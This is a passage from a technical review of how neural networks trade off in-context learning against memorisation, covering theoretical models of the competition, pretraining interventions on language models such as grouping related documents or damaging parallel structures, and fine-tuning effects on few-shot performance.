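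Their training data consist of *K* items, each a random list of 63 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A sequence presents 100 items with their labels and then repeats one of them without its label. The network has one attention layer followed by feed-forward layers. It memorised the items and never acquired ICL when *K* was far below a threshold of about 10,000, but acquired ICL without memorising when *K* was far above it. Close to the threshold, runs from different random starts ended with one strategy or the other and rarely with a mixture.

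A natural explanation is capacity: a network that cannot store all the items has to use the context. Nguyen and Reddy argue that speed is responsible instead, at least in this network. They assume that the feed-forward layers do all the memorising, that the attention layer does all the ICL, and that the network simply adds the two outputs. Two numbers then describe the attention layer. β measures how sharply attention focuses on the matching item, and *w* measures how strongly the copied label affects the output. Early in training, they change at the rates

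d*w*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*)(e^β − *c*₂*w*)

dβ/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*) *w* e^β

Here *N* is the number of items in the context and *c*₂ is a number between 0 and 1. The important quantity is *c*₁, the average probability that the feed-forward layers alone give to the wrong label. It starts near ½ and falls as these layers memorise.

Both rates are proportional to *c*₁, so memorisation slows ICL by removing the errors that would drive it. If memorisation has reduced *c*₁ from 0.5 to 0.01, ICL develops about fifty times more slowly. ICL does not slow memorisation until it has formed, because before then it hardly reduces the loss. When there are few items, *c*₁ falls almost to zero before β and *w* have grown, and ICL never appears. When there are many items, memorisation takes longer and ICL forms first. The time ICL takes to form depends exponentially on the starting values of the weights, which explains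 why identical data can lead to opposite outcomes near the threshold.

This model predicts that slowing memorisation will favour ICL even if the network could eventually memorise everything. It also predicts that longer contexts delay ICL, because it divides both rates by *N*. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar delay in their recall task. The time before recall emerged also grew as the 0.79th power of the number of different tokens, so doubling the vocabulary lengthened it by about 70%. More classes can therefore slow both strategies, and they favour ICL only when they slow memorisation more than ICL.

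The mathematical model also predicts that balancing the labels in every training context could prevent ICL. The query is one of the items shown, so if most of those items have the label +1, the answer is slightly more likely to be +1. This bias pushes *w* in the direction that leads to ICL. If every context has exactly 50 labels of each kind, the bias disappears, and some random starts can lead to a worse solution instead.

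Nguyen and Reddy saw ICL fade only when they penalised large weights more heavily in the attention layer than in the feed-forward layers, so speed alone does not make it fade. After ICL forms, memorisation continues slowly, and once the stored answers are good enough, the penalty can shrink the attention weights with little loss of accuracy. This agrees with the 2023 Omniglot experiments, where penalising the feed-forward layers preserved ICL but penalising the attention layers did not.

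The assumption that the two strategies use separate parts of the network conflicts with the clamping experiments, where both used the same second layer. Differences between the two setups could explain the conflict. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, each item arrives already joined to its label, and the network has feed-forward layers in which to memorise. The small network in the clamping experiments had to join items to labels in an earlier layer, and it had no feed-forward layers.

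Capacity may still matter in other cases. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes two thresholds in the number of training tasks. One arises because memorisation slows as tasks are added, while the generalising circuit takes about the same time to form. The other arises because the network has limited capacity. A network could therefore appear to fit either the speed or the capacity explanation, depending on which threshold an experiment tests.

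### Loss and complexity

The models above concern classification, where ICL means finding a matching example and copying its label. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues wanted a model that also covers tasks with no example to match. In one of their tasks, each urn contains several types of ball in fixed proportions. The network receives a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next one. Training uses a fixed set of *D* urns.

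The two ideal procedures correspond to those in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, so memorising here is again not pure IWL. The memorising procedure averages the proportions of the training urns, weighting each urn by how well it fits the draws. The generalising procedure counts how often each type has appeared and adds one to each count, which works for any urn.

A one-layer transformer learned the urn task without forming an induction head, and with a moderate number of urns it still moved from the generalising procedure to the memorising one during training. Competition within an induction circuit therefore cannot explain every case of transience, although it may explain transience in networks that have such a circuit.

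Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's output as a weighted average of the two procedures' predictions. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^−η), where

η = γ*T*^(1−*a*) · Δ*L* − ln 2 · (*K*_M^*b* − *K*_G^*b*)

- *T* is the number of training steps.
- Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising procedure's average loss is on the training tasks.
- *K*_M and *K*_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising procedures. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each as the size of a compressed file with the procedure's code and any data it needs. *K*_M grows with the number of tasks, because the file has to list them all.
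- *a*, *b* and γ are constants fitted to the network's behaviour. *a* makes later training steps count for less, *b* sets how strongly complexity counts, and γ scales the effect of the loss.

When η is 0, the two procedures have equal weight, and when it is 3, memorising has about 95% of the weight. Early in training, *T* is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. The loss term grows with training and eventually outweighs the complexity term, so the network switches to memorising, which is transience. The same formula explains the diversity threshold, because adding tasks makes memorising more complex and postpones the switch. With enough tasks, the network still generalises when training stops.

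Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

*T*\* = [ln 2 · (*K*_M^*b* − *K*_G^*b*) / (γΔ*L*)]^(1/(1−*a*))

If *a* were ½, for example, doubling the difference in complexity would make ICL last four times as long. More tasks also reduce Δ*L*, because a long enough list of urns gives nearly the same predictions as the counting procedure. As Δ*L* approaches zero, the switch can be delayed indefinitely. In the urn task, the time to the switch did grow faster than the number of urns. At the highest numbers of urns tested, where training ran for up to 10 million steps, the switch departed from the prediction because memorisation advanced more slowly than expected.

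Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants to 80% of the combinations of training length and task number, then checked it on the rest. On regression, its predictions matched the network's with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The fit is impressive for a formula with only three constants, but it depends on a rough measure of complexity. In three classification conditions, this measure did not capture how easily a network memorises a few items, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising procedure's code by five.

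They also dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the diversity threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the generalising procedure. In their own regression runs, networks with 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both procedures, but approached the memorising one faster. Those numbers are well below the thresholds Raventós and colleagues reported, but the networks differ, so the question remains open.

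This work suggests two further interventions. Wider feed-forward layers increased memorisation, and the fitted *b* fell as they widened, as if larger networks were penalised less for complexity. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes helped the network switch fully to memorising, whereas with a constant rate it often stopped partway. A developer who wants to keep ICL might therefore avoid lowering the rate, but the effect was fragile. In one setting, it appeared with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000.

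*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* gives an underfitting account that does not involve two rival procedures. In this account, the memorising solution is a sum of terms of increasing complexity, and the network learns the simpler terms first. This implies that early stopping, even at the best moment, will usually produce a network that falls short of the ideal generalising procedure.

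### The spread of training tasks

The spread of the tasks matters as well as their number. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) studies this spread, representing each task by a list of numbers θ, such as the coefficients of a regression. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values of θ are more common than in a bell-shaped one.

The error of ICL can be divided into two parts. One comes from task selection, which means working out from the examples which task the prompt contains. Heavy tails help with this part. A standard bell curve gives a task with θ = 6 a density of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. A Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, gives it about 0.002, roughly 360,000 times as much. A predictor that has learned the heavier-tailed distribution therefore needs far less evidence to settle on such an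 unusual task.

The other part is generalisation error, the gap between performance on the training sequences and on new ones. Here heavy tails hurt, because a limited sample of tasks represents the extremes badly. For *N* training tasks with sequences of length *T*, Azizian and Hasan prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most of the order of

(ln 1/δ)^(3/2) · *L*√*T*/√*N* · (1 + *A*√*T* + *BT*)

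*L* measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on any one item in the context, *A* how strongly the task affects the data, and *B* how strongly earlier items affect later ones. The guarantee requires δ ≥ *N*e^−*q*, where *q* is the highest whole power of θ's size that has a finite average. Heavier tails mean a smaller *q*. Since δ must also be below e⁻², *q* must be at least 12 for a training set of 10,000 tasks. The t-distribution above has a *q* of 2, so the guarantee does not cover it.

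The bound gives a guarantee rather than an estimate of the actual error, but Azizian and Hasan report that experiments on random processes support the trade-off. A developer with plenty of data could accept heavy tails to improve performance on unusual tasks, while one with little data might do better without them. The result concerns how well ICL works, not whether a network uses it instead of IWL. It is also only loosely related to the Zipfian distributions in the Omniglot experiments, which determine how often each class appears rather than how extreme it is.

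### Following the weights themselves

The gate, the two attention strengths and the complexity measure are simplifications researchers chose because they seemed plausible. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) derive a simpler description from the training process itself. They study attention-only transformers on tasks whose rule does not depend on which tokens appear, such as recalling a pair from the context or following a chain of several pairs.

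They prove that on these tasks the relevant weights can stay within a small set of combinations, each of which stands for one elementary action:

- matching a token with itself, which ICL uses to find an earlier occurrence
- matching a token with a partner memorised in training, which is IWL
- matching a position with itself or with the one before it, which a previous-token head needs

Later layers can apply these actions to whatever earlier heads have copied. For two layers with one head each and a context made of pairs, the construction gives 28 combinations: 4 for attention in the first layer, 16 for attention in the second and 8 for the output. If training starts inside this set, it stays there, so a researcher can track 28 numbers instead of every weight.

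Within this framework, Musat and colleagues prove that the statistics of the data affect the competition between ICL and IWL. They also find that when several ICL circuits could solve a task, the random starting weights determine which one forms, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. Runs near Nguyen and Reddy's threshold split in a similar way, but between ICL and memorisation.

An ordinary network starts outside the set. The proof shows that a network inside the set stays there during training, but the evidence that training moves other networks into the set comes only from experiments. The approach could still help test the other models, because it keeps all the interactions between the circuits instead of assuming that the circuits are separate or share parts.

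### Where the models agree and differ

The table compares the three main models on interventions that a developer could make.

| Change | Selection by error | Learning speed | Loss and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More classes or tasks | More ICL, as each class appears less often | More ICL, as memorising takes longer | More ICL, as memorising becomes more complex |
| Longer training | ICL fades if stored answers become more accurate | ICL fades if a weight penalty acts against it | ICL fades if memorising has a lower loss |
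| Larger network | Depends on how size changes each error | Depends on which strategy speeds up more | Less ICL, as complexity counts for less |

The models agree that more classes favour ICL. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) is consistent with this. It adapts Reddy's task to a transformer designed as an electronic circuit, and uses 10 classes to encourage memorisation and 100 to encourage ICL. Because the models agree on this effect, it cannot show which of them is right.

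Network size is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks needed more tasks before they generalised, which fits the loss–complexity model. In the 2023 Omniglot experiments, ICL lasted longer in wider networks, which does not fit it. However, those experiments widened the representation at every position, which could reduce interference between the strategies, while Wurgaft and colleagues widened only the feed-forward layers, where a network can memorise.

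The gate model selects a strategy for each input, so it can explain why, on skewed data, ICL faded on common classes before rare ones. The loss–complexity model has one weight for the whole network and would need an extension to explain this.

### When both strategies can reach the same loss

The models differ most when both strategies reach the same final accuracy. In the loss–complexity model, Δ*L* is then zero and only the complexity term matters, so ICL persists however long training lasts if it is the simpler strategy. In the learning-speed model, ICL persists if it forms first and no weight penalty removes it. In the toy loss with shared parts, from the clamping research, ICL also persists if it forms first and IWL has no long-run advantage.

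When the two predictors have equal errors, the gate model does not predict which strategy wins. Bryan Chan and colleagues suggest that the outcome then depends on which strategy is more accurate during training, which is hard to measure. They tested two cases in which the context always contained a relevant example. On artificial data with one example per context, ICL showed no sign of fading over millions of steps. On Omniglot, with one relevant and one irrelevant example per context, ICL weakened after a few million steps but did not disappear.

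The difference suggests that many apparent ties are not exact. On Omniglot, attention may have spread slightly over the irrelevant example, a weakness of ICL that Singh and colleagues suspected in 2023. If so, ICL can fade in all three models, although the learning-speed model still needs a weight penalty. The same weakness would help explain why exact copies of the query's drawing preserved ICL in the 2025 experiments.

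A developer could also break a tie by adding noise to the labels, which can favour either strategy depending on whether the errors are consistent within a sequence. Suppose each label is wrong with probability *p*. If any error appears in both the context label and the target label, copying is always right and memorising is wrong a fraction *p* of the time, so ICL wins. If the errors are independent, memorising is still wrong a fraction *p* of the time, but copying a single relevant example is wrong a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the time. When *p* is 10%, memorising is wrong 10% of the time and copying 18%, so IWL wins.

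### An experiment that could separate them

In the learning-speed model, the order in which strategies form can permanently decide the outcome. In the other two models, the long-run outcome depends on errors or complexity, not on what the network learned first. The dataset-switching experiments do not settle whether order has a permanent effect, because using the stored labels was also the better long-run strategy on their data.

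A cleaner test could use Nguyen and Reddy's network and task with no weight penalty. An experimenter would choose a number of items slightly below the threshold, where the network normally memorises, then train one group of networks as usual and a second with a much lower learning rate in the feed-forward layers only. The data, network size and best loss available to each strategy would be the same for both groups. If learning speed determines which strategy wins, the second group should acquire ICL and keep it, while the first should never acquire it. If error or complexity determines the winner, both groups should converge on the same strategy after enough training. The constants of the loss–complexity formula would have to stay fixed, because refitting them to the slower networks could hide a failed prediction.

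A variant of the experiment could test whether capacity affects the threshold by enlarging the feed-forward layers and adjusting their learning rate so that they memorise at the same speed as before. Any change in the threshold would then have to come from the network's size.

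## Pretraining experiments with language models

Experimenters can set the burstiness of a dataset exactly when they build it from drawings and labels. Researchers testing the same ideas on text have to select, reorder or corrupt passages, or change the network or its loss. They also lack the clean tests of the Omniglot task, and most pretraining studies measure in-context learning (ICL) without a matching test of in-weights learning (IWL).

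### An early change to the network

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues changed when induction heads form by altering the attention mechanism. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a "key", a list of numbers at each earlier position. Ordinarily, the key describes the token at that position, and an earlier layer has to add information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues mixed neighbouring keys directly:

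new key(*j*) = *s* · key(*j*) + (1 − *s*) · key(*j* − 1)

Each head learned its own *s*, a number between 0 and 1. A head could then find the token after an earlier *cat* without help from another layer. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, now formed them and showed the sudden gain in ICL seen in deeper models. Modified models with two or more layers showed the gain earlier than unmodified ones. The models were small and trained on about 10 billion tokens. The experiment is good evidence that the sudden gain happens only once the induction circuit forms, but it tested the timing of ICL and not whether the finished models relied more on context than on their weights.

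### Frequency and reliability of repeated pairs

When a token recurs, copying whatever followed it last time helps only if the same token follows again. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, therefore split burstiness, which Chan and colleagues had varied as a single property, into two quantities:

- Frequency is the share of tokens in a context that have already appeared there.
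- Reliability is the share of those repeats after which the same token follows as before.

In *red fox runs and red fox hides*, two of the seven words are repeats, so the frequency is 2/7. Of these two repeats, only *red* is followed by the same word as before, so the reliability is 1/2.

Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models with 50 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of semi-artificial text with a different combination of frequency and reliability. A program drew each token according to how often it follows the preceding one in web text, and enforced the chosen values in the second half of every 64-token sequence. To detect induction heads, they measured how strongly the best head attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one.

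Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, although both datasets contain the same number of repeated pairs. The fitted boundary is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

which gives these values:

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
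| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

The boundary marks where the fitted attention score reaches one half, so weaker heads can form slightly below it. Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on fully synthetic data. When a token had no influence on which token came next, the attention score showed no induction heads, even at a frequency and reliability of 0.9, though other measures showed partial signs of them. A Zipfian token distribution and categories of tokens that behave alike mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the data had both.

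These thresholds do not carry over to natural text. In CC100, the web corpus on which Aoyama and colleagues trained their other models, 64-token passages average a frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. The boundary would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on such passages did form induction heads. Even 1,024-token passages have an average reliability of only 0.14, below the required 0.21. One possible reason is that the program applied the same repetition rate to every token, whereas natural repetition may cluster in names and set phrases, which could teach copying even when the average is low. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is realistic. They speculate that the thresholds for natural text are a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1 to 0.15. They base this estimate on models with 32-token contexts, in which induction heads did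 not form properly, but context length changes more than repetition.

Another of their experiments kept the context at 64 tokens and used unaltered passages, chosen so that a set share contained at least one repeated pair. Induction heads grew stronger as the share rose, and none formed at 30%. Compared with the grid, this is better evidence that repetition matters in real text, although passages without repeats may also differ in subject or style.

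The share of repetitive passages had no clear effect on when the heads appeared. That depended on how much text the model processed before each update of its weights:

updates before induction heads appear ≈ 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62)

*B* is the number of sequences per update and *C* is the context length. Doubling *B* makes the heads form after about 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. The formula fits the researchers' own models, with 50 to 350 million parameters, and existing Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. Model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues warn that very long contexts may reverse the trend, because the earlier occurrence becomes harder to find. With 1,024-token contexts, the loss on new text was lowest at 64 sequences per update and rose with larger batches, even though the heads formed after fewer updates.

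The choice of corpus already changes these quantities considerably. Average reliability in 1,024-token passages is 0.14 for CC100, 0.29 for FineWeb and 0.54 for the Pile. Aoyama and colleagues did not train matched models on the three corpora, so the effect of these differences on ICL is unknown.

### Related documents in one context

Developers usually fill a model's context during pretraining with several short documents in random order. The earlier documents contain almost nothing that helps predict the later ones, much like the Omniglot sequences in which no example matches the query. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) instead places related documents in the same context.

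They represented each document as a list of numbers and found its ten nearest neighbours. They then built one path through all the documents, moving each time to the most similar unvisited neighbour and jumping to a document elsewhere when no unvisited neighbours remained. They cut this path into training contexts of 8,192 tokens. Each document appeared once, so only the order changed. The search and sorting took less than a day, compared with nine days of training for the largest model.

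Shi and colleagues trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters on 306 billion tokens. One control used the same documents in random order. A second control grouped each document with its nearest neighbours, but popular documents could recur in many contexts. All three versions were trained for the same number of steps. The table shows scores in percent.

| Test | Random order | Neighbours, with repeats | Related, each used once |
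|---|---|---|---|
| Classification from 32 examples | 66.0 | 61.8 | 71.3 |
| Natural Questions, no passages | 17.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| TriviaQA, no passages | 49.3 | 40.2 | 48.0 |
| Natural Questions, with passages | 28.5 | 20.1 | 32.2 |
| TriviaQA, with passages | 48.1 | 43.2 | 51.6 |
| Passages that contradict stored facts | 39.6 | 42.1 | 45.8 |

The questions without passages test what the weights store, so this study comes close to measuring both kinds of learning. Grouping related documents improved ICL on all seven classification datasets, with little or no loss of factual recall. Shi and colleagues attribute the small loss on TriviaQA to weaker memorisation. The trade-off was much milder than in most of the Omniglot experiments.

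The last row resembles the Flip test and should be read with the same caution. The model trained with repeated neighbours followed contradictory passages more often than the random-order model, but it was worse at learning from examples and at recalling facts. It may have followed the passages simply because it remembered the contradicted facts less well. The model trained on related documents without repeats scored higher on the conflict test and also kept its recall, which is more convincing evidence that it used context better.

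Grouping related documents helped only when near-duplicates were removed. In Shi and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.2 with documents in random order and 7.3 with related documents grouped, but 8.3 when the groups included near-duplicates. They suggest that a model with a near-duplicate in its context may just copy it. Exact copies of the query's drawing preserved ICL in the 2025 Omniglot experiments, but in text, models seem to learn too little from near-copies besides copying.

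### Removing parallel structures

Grouping related documents changes several things at once, including shared names, facts and phrasing. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to find the parts of ordinary text that support ICL and then damaged those parts.

Their candidate was the parallel structure, a pair of phrases in the same context that follow a similar template, such as *sales rose in March* and *profits fell in June*. Such a pair resembles two solved examples of the same task. To find these pairs automatically, they relied on the idea that if two phrases share a template, training a model on the first should help it predict the second.

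1. They took GPT-2 Small and updated its weights once on a batch of 128 successive tokens, each with its preceding text.
2. They compared the model's predictions of later tokens in the same context before and after the update, showing it only a few words before each token.
3. They scored each later token by ln *p*(after) − ln *p*(before), where *p* is the probability of the correct token, and treated the highest scores as parallel structures.

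Scoring a whole batch at once is an approximation, but the scores correlated at 0.71 with those from separate updates. The two phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, so the patterns often extended well beyond a sentence.

Chen and colleagues then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on a public imitation of GPT-2's original training text. In the damaged version, a random token replaced the last token of each later phrase. One control replaced the same number of tokens with random ones in arbitrary places, and another used clean text. Training stopped when the loss on held-out text levelled off, rather than after a fixed number of tokens.

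The test covered nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the input, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table shows the three larger models' average accuracy, in percentage points above guessing. The "long-range" column is another control, where the replaced tokens depended on distant context but were not part of parallel structures.

| Parameters | Clean text | Random places | Long-range | Parallel structures |
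|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 37.6 | 24.0 |

Damaging parallel structures lowered the score by an average of 51.1% across all four models, compared with 1.5% for random damage. The 1.5% average includes the two largest models, which scored higher after random damage than after clean text. Damaging parallel structures also lowered the score less in those two models (37% and 38%) than in the 345-million-parameter model (52%).

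The models trained on text with damaged parallel structures were worse at picking up tasks from a prompt, but they had not lost the underlying skills. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on 128 examples of each task, they scored within half a point of the models trained on randomly damaged text.

Exact repetition explains only part of the result. When Chen and colleagues spared pairs that ended in the same two tokens, the average score still fell by 37.9%, and accuracy on the copying task fell by 81.8% even though the text still contained those repeats. They conclude that ICL generalises between different kinds of parallel structure. However, this exception may not cover some simpler repeats, such as a name that recurs after a different word.

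The size of the effect also depends on how Chen and colleagues damaged the text. A random token removes a useful example and also penalises the model for expecting the pattern to continue. They chose this method because the GPT-2 models had already acquired ICL, and skipping the tokens would have left it in place. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a language model use its context less. Measuring how much ICL a model would acquire without ever seeing parallel structures would require training one from scratch.

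### Removing the incentive to copy

Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model from scratch and omitted from the loss the tokens that an induction circuit could predict, instead of corrupting them. These tokens made up nearly a third of the text. The control was a model of the same size trained with the usual loss.

The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads than the control and was much worse at copying, but it did about as well on tasks whose answer does not appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital.

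Those tasks draw on both the prompt and the weights. When the task is to name capitals, the examples show what to do and the weights supply the answer. The result is strong evidence that a model can recognise a task from examples without being good at copying. It is weaker evidence about learning new associations, such as invented names for the same cities, because the answer would then be found only in the prompt.

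This fits with the results of Chen and colleagues. Removing the incentive for exact copying left most task learning intact, whereas damaging looser parallels harmed both task learning and copying. Looser parallels may therefore matter more than exact repeats for learning tasks from examples, but the two studies used different models and kinds of intervention, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would train two models from scratch, one without a loss on exact repeats and the other without a loss on looser parallels, excluding the same number of tokens from the loss in each.

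### Growing and looping layers

A developer can also change how a model acquires its depth. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three designs, each of which applies 36 layers to every token by the end of training:

- The dense model has 36 separate layers from the start and 3 billion parameters.
- The grown model begins with four layers. At set points in training, the researchers duplicate the middle four layers, and the copies then train independently.
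- The looped model applies one block of eight layers twice, with the same weights each time. It has 28 distinct layers and about 2.45 billion parameters.

All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Kapl and colleagues also trained smaller sets, whose dense models had 360 million parameters (trained on 210 billion tokens) and 1.7 billion parameters (trained on 419 billion tokens). They trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller effects.

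In the largest set, the grown and looped models improved more with additional context than the dense model, but their early predictions were worse. The grown model caught up after about 1,000 tokens and then predicted better than the dense model, while the looped model was still behind at the end of the 4,096-token context. Both would score higher for ICL than the dense model on a measure that only subtracts late loss from early loss, such as Olsson and colleagues' ICL score, even though only the grown model ended up with better predictions.

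On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grown model's lead over the dense model widened as more examples were added to the prompt, reaching about seven percentage points with eight examples. The looped model's lead nearly disappeared with eight. Both models also led with no examples, so part of their advantage is probably better problem-solving rather than ICL. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that rely heavily on stored knowledge, the dense model scored 39.2%, the grown model 39.3% and the looped model 38.3%. Growing the model therefore caused no obvious loss of knowledge, though the MMLU prompts also included examples.

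Duplication seems to spread induction heads through the grown model. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from two heads that formed before the first duplication. Switching off many induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the dense one, both at learning from examples and at predicting later tokens. Function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, still mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples in all three models.

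Kapl and colleagues returned to Omniglot to test what happens when context and stored labels can both solve the task. They trained 12-layer networks on bursty sequences with fixed labels for 40 million steps, using four random starts per design. ICL rose and then gradually declined as IWL improved. The grown and looped networks kept more ICL than the dense network but had less IWL. They also learned sooner than the dense network when labels changed in every sequence, so that only ICL worked.

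A shallow start may explain much of the grown network's result, since it had about as much ICL and IWL as the dense four-layer network it grew from. This complicates earlier findings on depth. Singh and colleagues saw no consistent effect in 2023, while Chen, Wang and colleagues found more ICL with 12 layers than with four, though after only 100,000 steps. The looped network kept about as much ICL as the grown one but had much less IWL, so sharing weights may limit memorisation more directly. The evidence for a trade-off comes only from these networks trained on drawings, and Kapl and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on their language models.

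### What is untested at frontier scale

These interventions were tested by training models with at most 7 billion parameters on at most 419 billion tokens. By comparison, Dolma, one of the public corpora that Aoyama and colleagues measured, has three trillion tokens. It is unclear how the interventions would affect larger models, because their effects changed differently with model size. Damaging parallel structures had a smaller relative effect in larger GPT-2 models, while the improvement in perplexity from grouping related documents stayed the same or grew with size.

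It is also unclear whether the gains would persist through much longer training. In Shi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, the advantage in reading comprehension became consistent after about 150 billion tokens and lasted until training ended at 306 billion. But ICL in the Omniglot networks sometimes faded only after very long training, and structural ICL declined during the pretraining of the MultiBERTs and Pythia-1.4B. No published study has tested any of the interventions on text for a similar decline over trillions of tokens.

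Frontier models also undergo extensive further training before release, which could strengthen or erase an effect from pretraining. Shi and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly removes the effect they found. After they fine-tuned both models on tasks with long documents, the model trained on related documents scored 34.1 on average and the control scored 32.5, a smaller gain than on most of their other tests. They trained with contexts of 8,192 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

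The main gap at every model size is the lack of a text-based test that separates ICL from IWL as cleanly as the Omniglot tests do. Researchers could build one by adding invented facts to a pretraining corpus, some often and others rarely. Asking for a fact without context would measure IWL, teaching a new fact in the prompt would measure ICL, and contradicting a trained fact in the prompt would show whether the model follows the prompt or its weights. Running these tests throughout pretraining, with and without related documents or layer growth, would show whether either intervention improved the model's use of context or only weakened its stored knowledge.

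## Fine-tuning experiments with language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model on solved examples of one task, such as translation. They usually want the model to do the task with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), because short prompts are cheaper to run. Several groups have found that this training can weaken in-context learning (ICL), so the model benefits less when a user includes examples in the prompt (few-shot).

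### Why training on one task can erode in-context learning

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, explain the loss with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each task is a hidden list of *d* numbers, **θ**. A prompt contains *n* examples, each pairing an input **x**ᵢ with an output *y*ᵢ = **θ**·**x**ᵢ + noise, and then a query **x**. The model has a single attention layer in which the weights on different positions need not add up to one. If the entries of each input are independent and have a variance of 1, the model predicts, after long pretraining on many tasks,

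prediction = 1/(*n* + 1) · Σ *y*ᵢ(**x**ᵢ·**x**)

The model weights each example's output by **x**ᵢ·**x**, which measures how well the example matches the query. This gives the right answer on any task when there are enough examples. Without any examples, the model predicts zero because the pretraining tasks average to zero.

Suppose a developer now fine-tunes the model, without examples, on one task **θ**₀. The value matrix, which determines what attention copies, can store **θ**₀. But the matching step still multiplies the stored answer by **x**·**x**, the query's match with itself, which varies from query to query. The model can give exact zero-shot answers only if the matching disappears. Full fine-tuning therefore removes it from the query–key matrix, which determines where attention goes, and every position then gets the same weight:

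prediction = 1/(*n* + 1) · [**θ**₀·**x** + Σ (**θ**₀·**x**ᵢ + *y*ᵢ/*w*)]

Here *w* is a positive constant that the zero-shot loss does not determine. In a prompt with 20 examples, the stored answer **θ**₀·**x** is scaled down to 1/21 of its proper size, and the terms from the examples are unrelated to the query and largely cancel out. Longer prompts push the prediction towards zero, even on the task the developer trained the model on.

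As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose freezing the query–key matrix and training only the value matrix. The table shows the error above the unavoidable noise, calculated from their formulas for *d* = 5 and a task of size 1. Always predicting zero would give a value of 1. In the opposite task, −**θ**₀, every answer has the reverse sign.

| Training | No examples, trained task | Many examples, trained task | Many examples, opposite task |
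|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights, zero-shot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot and few-shot | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

The last row shows a drawback of adding few-shot prompts from the same task to the training data. The model learns to take only 8/9 of its answer from the examples, because the stored task supplies the other 1/9. On the opposite task, the two parts conflict, and the model gives 7/9 of the right answer. The error is small here, but it grows as the new task differs more from the trained one.

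Lee and colleagues trained small linear models, which matched these predictions. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the humanities questions of the MMLU exam set and tested it with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with seven (few-shot). Full fine-tuning raised zero-shot accuracy on humanities and lowered few-shot accuracy. Training only the value matrices gave similar zero-shot accuracy and preserved few-shot accuracy. Adding a few-shot loss improved few-shot accuracy on humanities but reduced it on science and mathematics questions. These results agree with the theory, but MMLU is a weak test of ICL because the answers depend mostly on stored knowledge. The model had probably also been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned to follow written requests), which the theory leaves out.

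### Memorised answers that override the prompt

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an answer that competes with the one in the prompt. Bryan Chan and colleagues, whose gate model selects whichever strategy has the lower error, tested this on Gemini Nano 1, a 1.8-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on eight questions of the form "Where does Kaitlyn live?", half with real names and cities and half with invented ones. They then put a statement contradicting the learned answer before each question, such as *Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg*. The original model answered *Kjheergg* all eight times. The table shows the fine-tuned model's answers.

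| Name | City in fine-tuning | Answer to the question alone | Answer after the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin | Buenos Aires | Buenos Aires | Kjheergg |
| Liz | London | London | Kjheergg |
| Kaitlyn | Kingston | Kingston | Kingston |
| Wiesa | Warsaw | Warsaw | Kjee |
| Cxx1h | Lkkl | Lkkl | Kxxh |
| Trrrrqe | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa |
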